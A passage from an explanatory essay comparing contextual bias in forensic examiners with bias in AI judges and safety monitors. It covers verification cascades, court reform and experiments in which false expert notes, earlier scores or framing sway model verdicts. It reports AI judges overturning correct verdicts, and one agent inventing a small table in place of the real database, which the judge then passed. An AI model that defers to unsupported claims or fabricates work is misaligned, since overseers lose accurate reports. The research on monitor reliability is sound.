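| 2.75 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 2.4% |
| 2.50 | 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.5% |
| 2.00 | 0.25 | 74.4% | 6.3% |

The thresholds in the top row are close to real examiners' thresholds. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation raises an innocent suspect's risk by half, and a shift of one standard deviation roughly quadruples it.

Most of that increase comes from innocent suspects who had an inconclusive comparison and an eyewitness against them. Thompson moves both thresholds together, so the more lenient examiner excludes fewer innocent suspects and calls more of their comparisons inconclusive. In the bottom row, false matches account for only about a tenth of the innocent people convicted. The exact figures therefore depend heavily on how his imaginary court treats inconclusive comparisons, but the fall in the value of a match doesn't depend on that.

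### Does context make experts more accurate?

In 2020, Curley and other colleagues argued that irrelevant context may promote accurate decisions. If most people who confess are guilty, an examiner who leans towards a match after a confession will more often be right. Thompson's own model partly supports this argument. He scored the court's verdicts so that convicting an innocent person counts ten times as heavily as acquitting a guilty one. When 90% of suspects were guilty, lowering the match threshold from 3.00 to 1.75 improved the score from 31 to 49. When only 10% were guilty, the same change cut it from 77 to 15. In *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) say the analysis proves that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. That is true within the model, but the model also shows that lower thresholds can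 sometimes be worth that risk on a purely utilitarian count.

The better reply is that the court counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a confession is ten times as likely from a guilty suspect as from an innocent one, and the examiner lowers her threshold to 2.0 when she hears about it. Her match now multiplies the odds of guilt by 39 and the confession multiplies them by 10, so together they multiply the odds by 390. A jury that doesn't know she lowered her threshold will use 500 for the match instead of 39, and so multiply the odds by 5,000. The examiner may be right more often while the court becomes worse at telling the guilty from the innocent, which Thompson calls the "criminalist's paradox".

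Examiners are also in a poor position to judge the rest of the case, because they hear about it from police and prosecutors. If they rely on a confession that is false, their conclusion will seem to confirm it independently.

### How one examiner's bias reaches the next

Forensic laboratories usually have a second examiner check important conclusions. If she knows the first examiner's conclusion, she may repeat any mistake in it. Dror uses "bias cascade" for cases where the same biasing information affects several people in turn, and "bias snowball" for cases where each person adds something new. In a snowball, a DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness picked out the suspect may lean towards concluding that the DNA could be his. If the fingerprint examiner then hears about both the eyewitness and the DNA result, she has two apparent reasons to expect a match, although the eyewitness's identification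 may have influenced the DNA result.

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of firearms casework, reports that second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of the proposed conclusions about the strength of the evidence when they didn't know them in advance, but with only 12.5% when they did. The odds that an examiner's proposal became the final conclusion were also about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners. The study can't show who was right, and many of these disagreements may have been about degree. Still, showing second examiners the proposed conclusion makes their review a poor way to find errors, because it removes most of the disagreement.

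An article in Scientific American describes a Rhode Island case in which examiners matched two cartridge cases that the same gun could not have fired. The marks on one had rounded corners and the marks on the other had square corners, but the examiners focused on a few lines that agreed. Colleagues who knew the first result compounded the error by verifying it, and an outside expert eventually found the mistake. In 2024 an Oregon court refused to let prosecutors tell a jury that a second firearms examiner had verified a conclusion, because that examiner had known the first one's conclusions before starting.

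### Linear sequential unmasking

The leading remedy is a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls what an examiner learns and when. In a fingerprint case it goes roughly like this:

1. A case manager who won't do the comparison reads the file and holds back anything irrelevant, such as a confession or a criminal record.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and writes down the features she sees.
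3. Only then does she see the suspect's print and compare the two. If she changes her notes, she records the change.
4. If she needs other relevant information, she gets the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items first, and again records any change of mind.

Many advocates also want a second examiner to verify the result without knowing it.

Even relevant information can bias an examiner if she sees it too early. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print at some point, but if she sees it first, she may start finding its features in a blurred crime-scene print. The US Justice Department's inspector general found this kind of circular reasoning in the Mayfield error. Partly in response, the FBI laboratory moved towards a linear procedure, in which examiners analyse the crime-scene print first. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that handwriting examiners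 likewise study the disputed document before they see any of the suspect's writing.

The reasoning behind the sequence is good, but there is little direct evidence that it works, and it didn't work in two preregistered experiments. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, mostly without experience, to assess whether a fictional man convicted of rape would reoffend. Participants filled in a standard risk scale, learned that it put him at below-average risk, and said whether their own assessment would differ. Some also read irrelevant details meant to make him seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for his victim, either before or after they used the scale.

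| What participants read | Share who departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 48% |
| Irrelevant details before the scale | 76% |
| Irrelevant details after the scale | 72% |

Nearly everyone who departed from the result went higher. Withholding the details helped a great deal, but delaying them helped little, if at all. Similarly, in *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. Context didn't affect the scores, but it strongly biased the final judgement, whether participants received it before or after scoring.

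Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who support the procedure, replied that it calls for excluding irrelevant information, not delaying it. They also criticised the risk study for telling participants the correct score, which no expert would get in practice. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere answer that forensic psychologists get little guidance on which case information to consider, so they probably often use irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere gave all participants the correct score so that they would have the same starting point. They accept that experts need testing too, and still consider the full procedure promising.

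Neither experiment tested the central step for fingerprints, which is to record the features of the questioned print before seeing the suspect's. But they do suggest that an early judgement won't protect a later one from irrelevant information if the expert is free to overrule the early one.

### What a monitor learns from the verdicts

Records of an expert's past verdicts usually don't show what she knew when she gave them. Suppose a company warns its reviewers about one project after a security scare, and for the next month they flag 15% of the project's harmless transcripts instead of the usual 5%. The project's agents happen to use an unusual database tool. The verdicts and transcripts used to train a monitor include the flags and the tool but not the warning, so the monitor learns to treat the tool as suspicious. If the scare turns out to be a false alarm, the company can tell the reviewers,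 but the monitor will keep flagging the tool until the company retrains it.

If warnings are uncorrelated with anything in the transcripts, they do less damage. The monitor can't predict from a transcript whether a warning influenced the verdict, so it mostly learns a slightly lower threshold for all transcripts.

Accurate context causes a different problem. Suppose reviewers often receive good tips about which agents have misbehaved. Their verdicts will be more accurate than the transcripts alone would allow, and they will score very well on a test that includes the tips. A monitor that sees only the transcripts can't match that accuracy, because much of it came from the tips. If the company applies the reviewers' error rate to the monitor, it will underestimate how often the monitor is wrong.

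Having several reviewers label a transcript doesn't help much if each one sees the previous reviewer's verdict. The firearms field study suggests that most of their disagreement would disappear, and the company would mistake the resulting agreement for confidence. Reviewers who see the monitor's suspicion score before they read a transcript may also defer to it, as fingerprint examiners deferred to the order of the search results. If the company then retrains the monitor on their verdicts, the monitor is partly learning from its own scores. This happens whether or not AI judges are swayed by irrelevant information.

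The company can avoid much of this bias by asking reviewers for a verdict before they see any tips, scores or colleagues' opinions, and storing it separately from their final decision. It should train the monitor on the early verdict. It should also log what each reviewer knew, so that engineers can check whether reviewers flag more cases after a warning.

The company doesn't have to discard the tips. A fingerprint examiner can leave the confession to the jury, but most transcripts have no jury to review them after the monitor does, so something else has to take an agent's record into account. The company can do that openly, for instance by flagging transcripts from a previously misbehaving agent at a lower suspicion score. The record then counts once, in a rule that people can inspect and change.

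## What did forensic reformers demand, and what changed?

Reformers mainly demanded that someone measure how often examiners are right before courts rely on them. They also wanted confessions and criminal records kept away from examiners.

Pressure for reform came from DNA testing, which exposed wrongful convictions that rested partly on forensic evidence, and from the Mayfield error. Congress asked for a review, and in 2009 the National Academy of Sciences published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter of the manual that federal judges consult on scientific evidence, recounts the 2009 report's main conclusion that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, nobody had rigorously shown that any method of matching features could consistently, and with high certainty, link evidence to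 a specific person or object. There were too few studies of accuracy and no good figures on how rare particular features are. Without those figures, a match is hard to interpret, since two shoeprints with a very common sole pattern may come from different shoes. Examiners also had no reliable way to discover their errors.

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences supported the report's recommendations. A prosecutor told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the report was an "agenda-driven attack upon well-founded investigative techniques", and Senator Jeff Sessions objected to describing principles he considered proven as uncertain. The Justice Department and the US standards agency NIST later set up a National Commission on Forensic Science, which approved 20 recommendations, including proficiency tests for examiners in fields that had no accreditation body. In 2017 Sessions, by then Attorney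 General, let the commission's charter expire.

### The argument in 2016

While the commission was still at work, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published the report that people still argue about. Its reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Examiners compare marks by judgement, and nobody can check that judgement by reading through its steps.
2. Anyone who wants to know how often it is right therefore has to test examiners on cases with known answers.
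3. Experience, training and accreditation are no substitute, because none of them shows how often examiners are right.
4. For most methods of comparison, nobody had run enough well-designed tests.

Experts shouldn't claim more accuracy than tests have shown. PCAST wrote that if a method gives false positives one time in 50, an expert shouldn't imply that it does better. If nobody has tested the method, an expert has no basis for claiming any particular accuracy.

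PCAST also distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. Foundational validity means that a method can, in principle, give accurate and repeatable results on the kind of material it is meant for. PCAST held that only black-box studies can show this when the method depends on judgement. Validity as applied means that a particular examiner can use the method well and did so in the case at hand. The National Academies' guide gives the example of a competent fingerprint examiner who compares a print more smudged than any in the studies. Nobody knows how accurate she is on such a print, even though the method is sound.

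PCAST left inconclusive answers out of its error rate calculations, and it wanted courts to hear the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the rate a study observed. In the 2011 fingerprint study, 3,628 comparisons of prints from different fingers ended in a definite answer, and six of those answers were false matches, or one in 604. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 306, so PCAST used that figure. For firearms, it found only one study with a suitable design, which had an observed rate of one in 66 and an upper limit of one in 46.

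On this basis PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, with several caveats. It found the evidence insufficient for firearms, footwear, bitemarks, microscopic hair comparison and DNA mixtures from more than three people. Researchers have since run another large fingerprint study and many more on firearms, so the claim that nobody had run enough tests is now dated. The firearms studies remain in dispute, and statisticians still disagree about how to count inconclusive results.

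### The Justice Department's reply

In January 2021, a week before the administration changed, the Justice Department published a statement against the PCAST report. It had a practical reason, because several courts had recently cited the report when they limited what firearms examiners could tell a jury, according to the press release, which the security news site HSToday reprinted.

The Department objected to PCAST's claim that feature comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. The objection is serious because an examiner comparing two bullets under a microscope recognises a pattern, much as a birdwatcher recognises a species, rather than reading a number off a scale. The law has long let people testify from that kind of skill, and Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, lists experience as one thing that can qualify a witness. The National District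 Attorneys Association had already concluded that experience-based methods don't need validation studies.

A firearms examiner's conclusions can be tested even if she isn't measuring anything. When she tells the jury that a particular gun fired a particular bullet, her statement is either true or false, and researchers can count how often such statements are true. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that the reliability requirement covers technical knowledge as well as science. In its January 2017 reply to critics, PCAST noted that none of them had named a way besides such testing to show that a subjective method is accurate. The National Academies' guide leaves judges with the same problem, because a method's defenders still have to establish its accuracy somehow, even if they call it non-scientific.

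The Department had a stronger case when it argued that PCAST's criteria for a good study are too narrow. Ted Hunt, in a 2018 reply to PCAST, agreed that methods need empirical testing but thought that more kinds of test should count. He has a point, because the firearms studies, though flawed, show that examiners have some skill, and a simple ruling of "valid" or "not valid" discards that information. But the studies don't give a jury the trustworthy error rate it needs to weigh a match.

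A handful of examiners make most of the false matches, so no single error rate fits every examiner. A defender of the Department could also use this to argue against testing, but it is a reason to test individual examiners as well as the discipline as a whole.

The Innocence Project (2021), which works to free wrongly convicted people, accused the Department of "rejecting the scientific principles and values" in the PCAST report and called on it to retract its statement. The Union of Concerned Scientists also called for a retraction in Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), which pointed out that nobody had signed the statement.

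### Would casework, peer review and declared tests be enough?

Many practitioners think that a long record of casework, review by colleagues and regular proficiency tests already show that examiners can be trusted.

An examiner's long record is good evidence of her accuracy only if her mistakes come to light. Suppose that over her career she compares 5,000 pairs of marks from different sources and wrongly declares a match in 1% of them, or 50 pairs. If each false match has a 2% chance of ever being discovered, there is about a 36% chance that she retires without one known error. Convictions don't independently confirm her matches, because her testimony helps to produce them. The FBI seems to have accepted at least part of this argument. The National Academies' guide reports that the FBI now prohibits its examiners from citing the number of examinations they have done as a sign that their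 conclusion is accurate.

In a crime laboratory, peer review usually means that a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. This is worth doing, particularly when the second examiner doesn't know the first one's decision. An independent second examiner would have contradicted all six false matches in the 2011 fingerprint study. But the laboratory learns only how often two examiners agree. If both exclude a true match because the finger twisted on the surface, the laboratory will record their error as a verified exclusion.

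Declared proficiency tests come closest to what PCAST wanted, because they have known answers and test a particular person, but many are too easy. PCAST quoted the head of a large commercial test provider as saying that the forensic community favours easy tests, and the National Academies' guide warns that the tests don't simulate realistic crime-scene samples. Even so, Garrett and Mitchell's *The Proficiency of Experts* (2018) reviewed twenty years of fingerprint proficiency tests and found "surprisingly high rates of false positive identifications". It also concluded that credentials and experience are often poor proxies for proficiency. An examiner who passes a declared test has shown that she can handle cases of that difficulty when she knows her answers will be marked. That rules out gross incompetence, but it is weak evidence of how well she judges smudged prints in routine casework.

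### Why so few laboratories test blind

Blind proficiency tests would remove much of this uncertainty. Medical and drug-testing laboratories use them routinely, but they are rare in forensic science. A federal survey found that only about one in ten publicly funded US crime laboratories used them in 2014.

*Implementing Blind Proficiency Testing in Forensic Laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) describes the obstacles to blind testing, drawing on a meeting of directors and quality managers from state and local laboratories. Most of the obstacles were practical. Somebody has to make a mock case realistic enough to fool an experienced examiner, which takes money and staff time. A police department has to agree to submit it, because real evidence comes from the police. The laboratory then has to track the case through a records system that may have no way to mark it as a test, and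 make sure nobody releases the result as though it were real.

Laboratory culture is also an obstacle. Forensic laboratories have traditionally presented their work as free of error, and managers have a reason not to look for mistakes, since they may have to disclose what they find and a defence lawyer may later ask about it. Houston's blind testing programme shows that a determined director can overcome these obstacles, but it is much less clear that an ordinary director has any reason to try.

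### What the courts did

A judge who doubts a forensic method can admit the testimony, exclude it, or admit it with limits. After the PCAST report, several judges limited firearms testimony. In 2019 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled in *United States v. Tibbs* that the examiner could say at most that the gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. That year a federal court in New York barred an examiner from declaring a match. In 2023 Maryland's highest court held, four to three, that a trial judge should not have let an examiner tell the jury without qualification that bullets came from a particular gun.

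These rulings are a compromise, and not obviously a good one. A juror who hears that a gun "cannot be excluded" doesn't learn whether the same is true of one gun in ten or one in a million, and still isn't told an error rate. Federal judges had already limited handwriting testimony in the same way as early as 1999.

Many other judges let the testimony in and left the jury to weigh its weaknesses. In 2022 a Florida federal court admitted a fingerprint witness's testimony although it thought the witness "barely" qualified. The rule-makers amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly to stop this. The party that offers an expert must now persuade the judge that her method is more likely than not reliable, and that she applied it reliably in the case. According to the official note, the judge should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate, and forensic experts should avoid claiming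 absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

The 2025 guide follows the same structure, calling for separate proof of foundational reliability, the expert's qualifications, and reliability as applied. Its advice is not binding, but it warns judges that many of the rulings they might rely on predate the 2009 and 2016 reports.

Some changes came from outside the courts. The FBI stopped its examiners from claiming zero error or a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", and began to monitor their testimony. The Justice Department still uses the term "source identification", which critics consider equivalent to the old claim of certainty. Its policies cover only its own witnesses, so state and local laboratory examiners who testify in federal cases may not follow them.

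So the reformers changed what experts may say in court more than they changed what anyone knows about a particular examiner's accuracy.

### Would proposed Rule 707 treat machines the same way?

Software increasingly makes these comparisons. If an expert relies on an AI system, the judge examines that reliance under Rule 702. But a party might instead offer the output through a police officer who ran a face-recognition program without knowing how it works. No expert is testifying in that case, so it isn't clear that the rule applies.

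Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to such output. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft. The Justice Department dissented, arguing that Rule 702 already covers AI and that the problem is speculative. The American Association for Justice feared that the draft would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only wealthy parties could afford the technical experts.

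The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but decided not to send it out for another round of comment. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that it wanted to hear from technical experts first. Bloomberg Law calculated at the time, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee met again in October 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. For now, no special federal rule governs AI evidence offered without an expert.

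The revised draft would hold machine output to the standard for human experts. The output would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. In practice, the machine might face a tougher test. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether its training data represent the relevant population, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and show, for example with validation studies, that it rarely errs. Firearms examiners can't fully explain how they recognise a match either, yet courts have admitted their testimony for decades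 without requiring comparable evidence.

The draft is less demanding than PCAST in one respect. Under the draft, an expert would normally explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Validation tests that show a low error rate are an alternative for "exceptional circumstances" in which no expert gives that explanation. PCAST would have put the tests first, because a convincing explanation of how a system works doesn't show how often it is wrong. A good expert would presumably include test results, but the draft doesn't explicitly require them.

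### What carries over to a monitor

The demand that accuracy be measured before anyone relies on it applies to monitors with little change. The security reviewer's colleagues trust her for much the same reasons that practitioners gave for trusting firearms examiners, and those reasons are no better grounds for relying on a monitor that copies her.

The company has to test the system as well as the method. If the reviewer catches 90% of planted sabotage with her checklist, that is evidence that the checklist can work when she uses it. A language model may read the same items differently, and next year's model may read them differently again, so each model needs its own test. The results also may not hold for transcripts that are much longer or stranger than any in the test, just as results on clear fingerprints may not hold for smudged ones. Monitors are easier to test than human examiners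 in some ways. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a monitor and needs to test only one, whereas testing one firearms examiner reveals little about her colleague. The company can also slip test cases into the monitor's queue without a police department's help, although making them realistic is still hard.

Courts are much harder to replace. A defendant's lawyer wants the match thrown out and can demand the examiner's error rate, and a judge can exclude the match. When a company decides to rely on a monitor, nobody has either role. A court would examine the monitor only if somebody offered its output as evidence or sued after harm had occurred.

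The incentives to demand testing are also different for monitors. Defence lawyers attack false matches, because those put their clients in prison, but have no reason to complain about wrong exclusions. A monitor's equivalent of a wrong exclusion is missed sabotage, and the agent responsible won't report it. Even in criminal cases, where judges had the power to ask for error rates and defendants had good reason to press them, fourteen years passed between the 2009 report and the amended rule, with its note that judges should ask for an error rate where possible. Somebody else would have to insist on testing a monitor before it goes into use, perhaps a regulator, an insurer, or a manager who doesn't answer to the team that built it.

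## Do AI judges show the same biases?

AI judges change their verdicts in response to irrelevant information, and in one large experiment they abandoned about a quarter of their correct verdicts. An AI judge is a model that grades other models' work, so a monitor is one kind of AI judge. Most of the experiments asked judges whether an agent had finished its task or whether code was secure, not whether an agent had committed sabotage. They are evidence about the models a company would build a monitor from, but only indirect evidence about monitors.

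### A false note from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested judges that could check an agent's work for themselves. Each judge received the agent's transcript and tools to run code, query databases, open files or search the web. Such a judge ought to be hard to mislead, because it doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of what the agent did.

The judges were two Claude models from Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judged about 980 transcripts from five collections of tasks: databases, file systems, web research, work in a command-line terminal, and bug fixes in real software. Automatic checks supplied the ground truth. For each transcript, the experiment went like this:

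1. The judge decided three times whether the agent had completed its task, and the researchers took the majority verdict.
2. The researchers added a note to the judge's instructions. It claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the transcript and had confidently reached the opposite verdict.
3. The judge decided three more times, and the researchers again took the majority.

The note contained no evidence. These are the results for verdicts that were correct without it:

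| Judge | Correct without the note | Wrong with the note | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 | 11% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 40% matches Opus's average across the five collections. Some individual results were much worse, such as Qwen abandoning 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks. Sonnet abandoned only 10 of its 393 correct verdicts on bug fixes, but it may have had an unfair advantage because the agent that wrote those fixes was also Sonnet, and models tend to favour their own work.

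Opus was the most accurate of the four judges without the note, at 76.3%, so a company choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked it. But Opus was also the easiest to mislead. If a false note accompanied every case it would otherwise get right, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four.

The design closely resembles the 2006 experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-judged their own old cases, but it is far larger, with 2,876 correct verdicts. Its main weakness is the lack of a second set of runs without the note, which would show how many verdicts change anyway. Taking the majority of three runs removes much of that noise, but not all. Noise can't plausibly explain Opus's 38%, but it could explain part of the 8% of correct verdicts overturned by a much weaker note, in which somebody admitted to having "only skimmed" the transcript.

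Brown and colleagues also varied the wording, using Sonnet and a different task. Sonnet marked which kinds of error a failed transcript contained, then read a note, and the researchers measured what share of the unmarked kinds it went on to mark. It marked 80% when the note said a domain expert had found the errors, and 38% when the note credited an earlier AI judge. In another comparison, it marked 62% when the note said "definitely" and 22% when the note said "possibly". Asking Sonnet to check for errors had much less effect than asserting that they were there. A company that wants to pass a reviewer's suspicion to its monitor should therefore phrase it as something to check.

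In four of the five collections, notes that falsely claimed failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that falsely claimed success (53% against 14% on web research). In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that the models they tested often rejected correct code even without a note, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. For a monitor, wrongly rejecting good work is the safer error, since a false alarm usually does less harm than missed sabotage. But the exception in Brown and colleagues' study was bug fixing, the closest of the five to a coding agent's daily work. There, notes that falsely claimed success overturned 36% of correct verdicts, and notes that falsely claimed failure overturned 21%.

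### Right conclusion, wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful changes into three types.

In over-trust, the judge investigates about as well as it did without the note and reaches the right conclusion, but then gives the note's verdict instead. One agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements, then failed the agent anyway, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

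A judge hallucinates when it makes up a fact or a requirement to support the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly but still failed it, falsely claiming that it had worked in the wrong folder.

In under-investigation, the judge stops checking once it finds something that agrees with the note. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it invented a table of 12 and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the real records, noticed the problem and scored the work at 25 out of 100. When it was told in a note that the work was complete, it never queried the real records and gave a score of 95.

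More tools or more time might help with under-investigation, but they won't help a judge that already has the right answer. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's, while the two open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly over the three types. Other AI models did this sorting, which is some reason to doubt it, so three people independently labelled 97 of the changes without seeing the models' labels. By majority vote, they labelled 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The models labelled far more cases as hallucination (26, compared with 9), but over-trust was the most common type in both sets of labels.

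The two Claude judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict when they had investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues conclude from this that prompting a judge to look harder won't fix the problem. The evidence for that is thin, because the judges chose how long to investigate, and hard cases probably take longer and are also easier to get wrong. The other two judges made fewer harmful changes when they investigated for longer.

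Deferring was arguably reasonable, because an expert's opinion is evidence and the judge had no way of knowing that this expert didn't exist. But a company that then combined the judge's verdict with the expert's opinion would count that opinion twice, as with the examiner who hears about a confession. In the database case, the judge had also checked the requirements directly, so the expert's opinion could add very little.

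### What a warning can do

The note always opposed the verdict Sonnet gave without it, so it was right whenever that verdict was wrong. In those cases, Sonnet often switched to the correct answer. With these corrections included, Sonnet's overall accuracy barely changed, from 74.7% to 75.1%, but Opus's fell from 76.3% to 62.3%.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. In one line, they warned it that any earlier review might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion. They made it cite evidence for each requirement. They gave it a page of advice based on its own past mistakes. They also added a second pass to discard any "fail" verdict that didn't cite a specific fault.

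| Remedy | Harmful changes, before and after | Helpful changes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One-line warning | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Cite evidence | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| Page of advice | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Second pass | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

(The 18% is higher than the 11% in the raw counts, probably because it gives less weight to the large bug-fixing collection, where Sonnet rarely changed its mind.)

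The warning did best against harmful changes and costs almost nothing, but it also made Sonnet ignore notes that were right. Whether that is a good trade depends on the notes. Let $q$ be the chance that a note is right when it contradicts the judge. On these figures, the judge does better without the warning if

$$0.30q - 0.18(1-q) > 0.12q - 0.05(1-q)$$

which is true when $q$ is above about 42%. In the experiment, the notes contradicted a judge that was right about three-quarters of the time, so they were right only about a quarter of the time and the warning was worth having. A company whose reviewers win most of their disagreements with the monitor might lose accuracy by adding it, assuming the monitor responds to good notes at the same rates.

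Even so, the helpful changes are less valuable than they look, because only about a third of them across the four judges came from a better investigation. Another 29% came from judges deferring to a note that happened to be right. The 5% is also probably optimistic, because the researchers knew what kind of note the warning had to counteract when they wrote it.

### Scores from an earlier round

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

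AI judges often work in loops, where one model revises a text until another gives it a passing score, and the earlier scores may stay in the judge's prompt. In August 2026, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested whether these scores bias the judge in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers told the models in the prompt that the text was a revision and gave a previous score, which they had drawn at random from below the pass mark. The experiment produced 185,271 valid scores.

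Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included a previous score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but Llama-3.3-70B's dropped by only 0.03. The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its average by less than 0.01, well within the uncertainty. Claude's lower scores reduced the share of texts that passed by 22 percentage points.

The effect was weak on code reviews, where the average drop was 0.05, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. This is mildly encouraging for monitors that read code, but the study included only five code reviews, and Kapetanovic and colleagues found that models varied more on them than on the other texts.

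It isn't clear that this is anchoring in the strict sense. GPT-4.1's average score for one piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made almost no difference whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the number itself were lowering the score, 1.0 should have lowered it more. GPT-4.1 may instead have been reacting to being told that somebody had already rejected the text. On one of the summaries, however, lower previous scores did produce lower new ones.

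Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real data from a system that checks marketing messages for prohibited content, with human labels as the ground truth. GPT-4.1 classified 219 messages twice, once with a wrong label from a supposed earlier check and once without. It classified 167 correctly without the label, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those (10.18%) when the prompt included it.

Another result from the same data may matter more for companies that use one model to check another. An earlier classifier had mislabeled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't have the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did, so seeing the label roughly halved the number of errors it corrected. Similarly, second firearms examiners disagree far less when they know the first examiner's conclusion.

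Warnings gave mixed results. An instruction to disregard the history stopped a wrong label from reducing GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the marketing messages. But on the one summary where the researchers tried a warning, the score still dropped by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without it, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split. In tests of three models, debiasing prompts greatly reduced the tendency to pick whichever option came first, but slightly worsened biases of judgement, the family that includes anchoring. The surest remedy is to leave irrelevant history out of the prompt. Withholding irrelevant details also worked best with people, and helped far more than revealing them later.

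### The sentence before the code

Looking for security flaws in code is closer to a monitor's job. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different sentences around it. In some prompts, they described the code's author as a principal security engineer or a junior developer. In others, they told the model that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. In a third set, they changed the framing, for example by pointing out that recognising safe code prevents delays, or that missing a flaw can lead to a breach.

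Framing had the largest effect. On average, the gap between the reassuring and alarming versions was 33.2% of the share of flaws a model normally found, compared with 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Nearly all the effect of the sentences about delays and breaches came from the one about delays, which cut the share of flaws found in C and C++ code by about 25 percentage points. This should worry anyone who runs a monitor, because a company with too many false alarms might well add a line about them to the instructions and could then miss many more attacks without knowing it.

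Every model responded to framing in the expected direction, but not to the other cues. GPT-5.2 found fewer flaws when the prompt called the code vulnerable than when it called the code safe.

When a cue made a model find more flaws, false alarms rose by almost exactly the same number of percentage points. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to a volume knob, and it looks like the lowered threshold in Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners. But the models' low skill limits the comparison. Half of the C and C++ samples contained a flaw, and only about half of the models' flags were correct, so the models could barely tell flawed code from fixed code. When a detector with that little skill flags more, detections and false alarms have to rise together. With a more skilled monitor, detections might rise more than false alarms, or less.

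The models' explanations also suggest that the extra detections didn't come from closer reading. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 missed a flaw when the prompt didn't name an author but flagged the code when the prompt attributed it to a senior engineer. It identified the real flaw in only two of them. Context also mattered more for flaws that require reasoning about what a program does than for flaws with a recognisable pattern, just as it affects people more when the fingerprints are difficult.

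### What a questionnaire missed

The broadest measurement comes from *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), which covers 45 models, eight biases and more than 2.8 million answers to short scenarios. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of answers that fitted a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen model. These shares can include answers that a bias did not change, because a model that answered at random would also pick the biased option fairly often. The 57.3% may therefore partly reflect guessing by a very small model.

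Larger models were generally less biased, and nearly all of them did well on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. GPT-4.1 avoided the biased answer 99% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. Brown and colleagues' results show that a false note is still a risk, probably because the task was different. The questionnaire tests, for example, whether a model sticks with a patient's guess of flu after a doctor mentions strep throat. It doesn't put a confident expert's verdict into the instructions of a model with a long transcript to assess.

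### Where does the bias come from?

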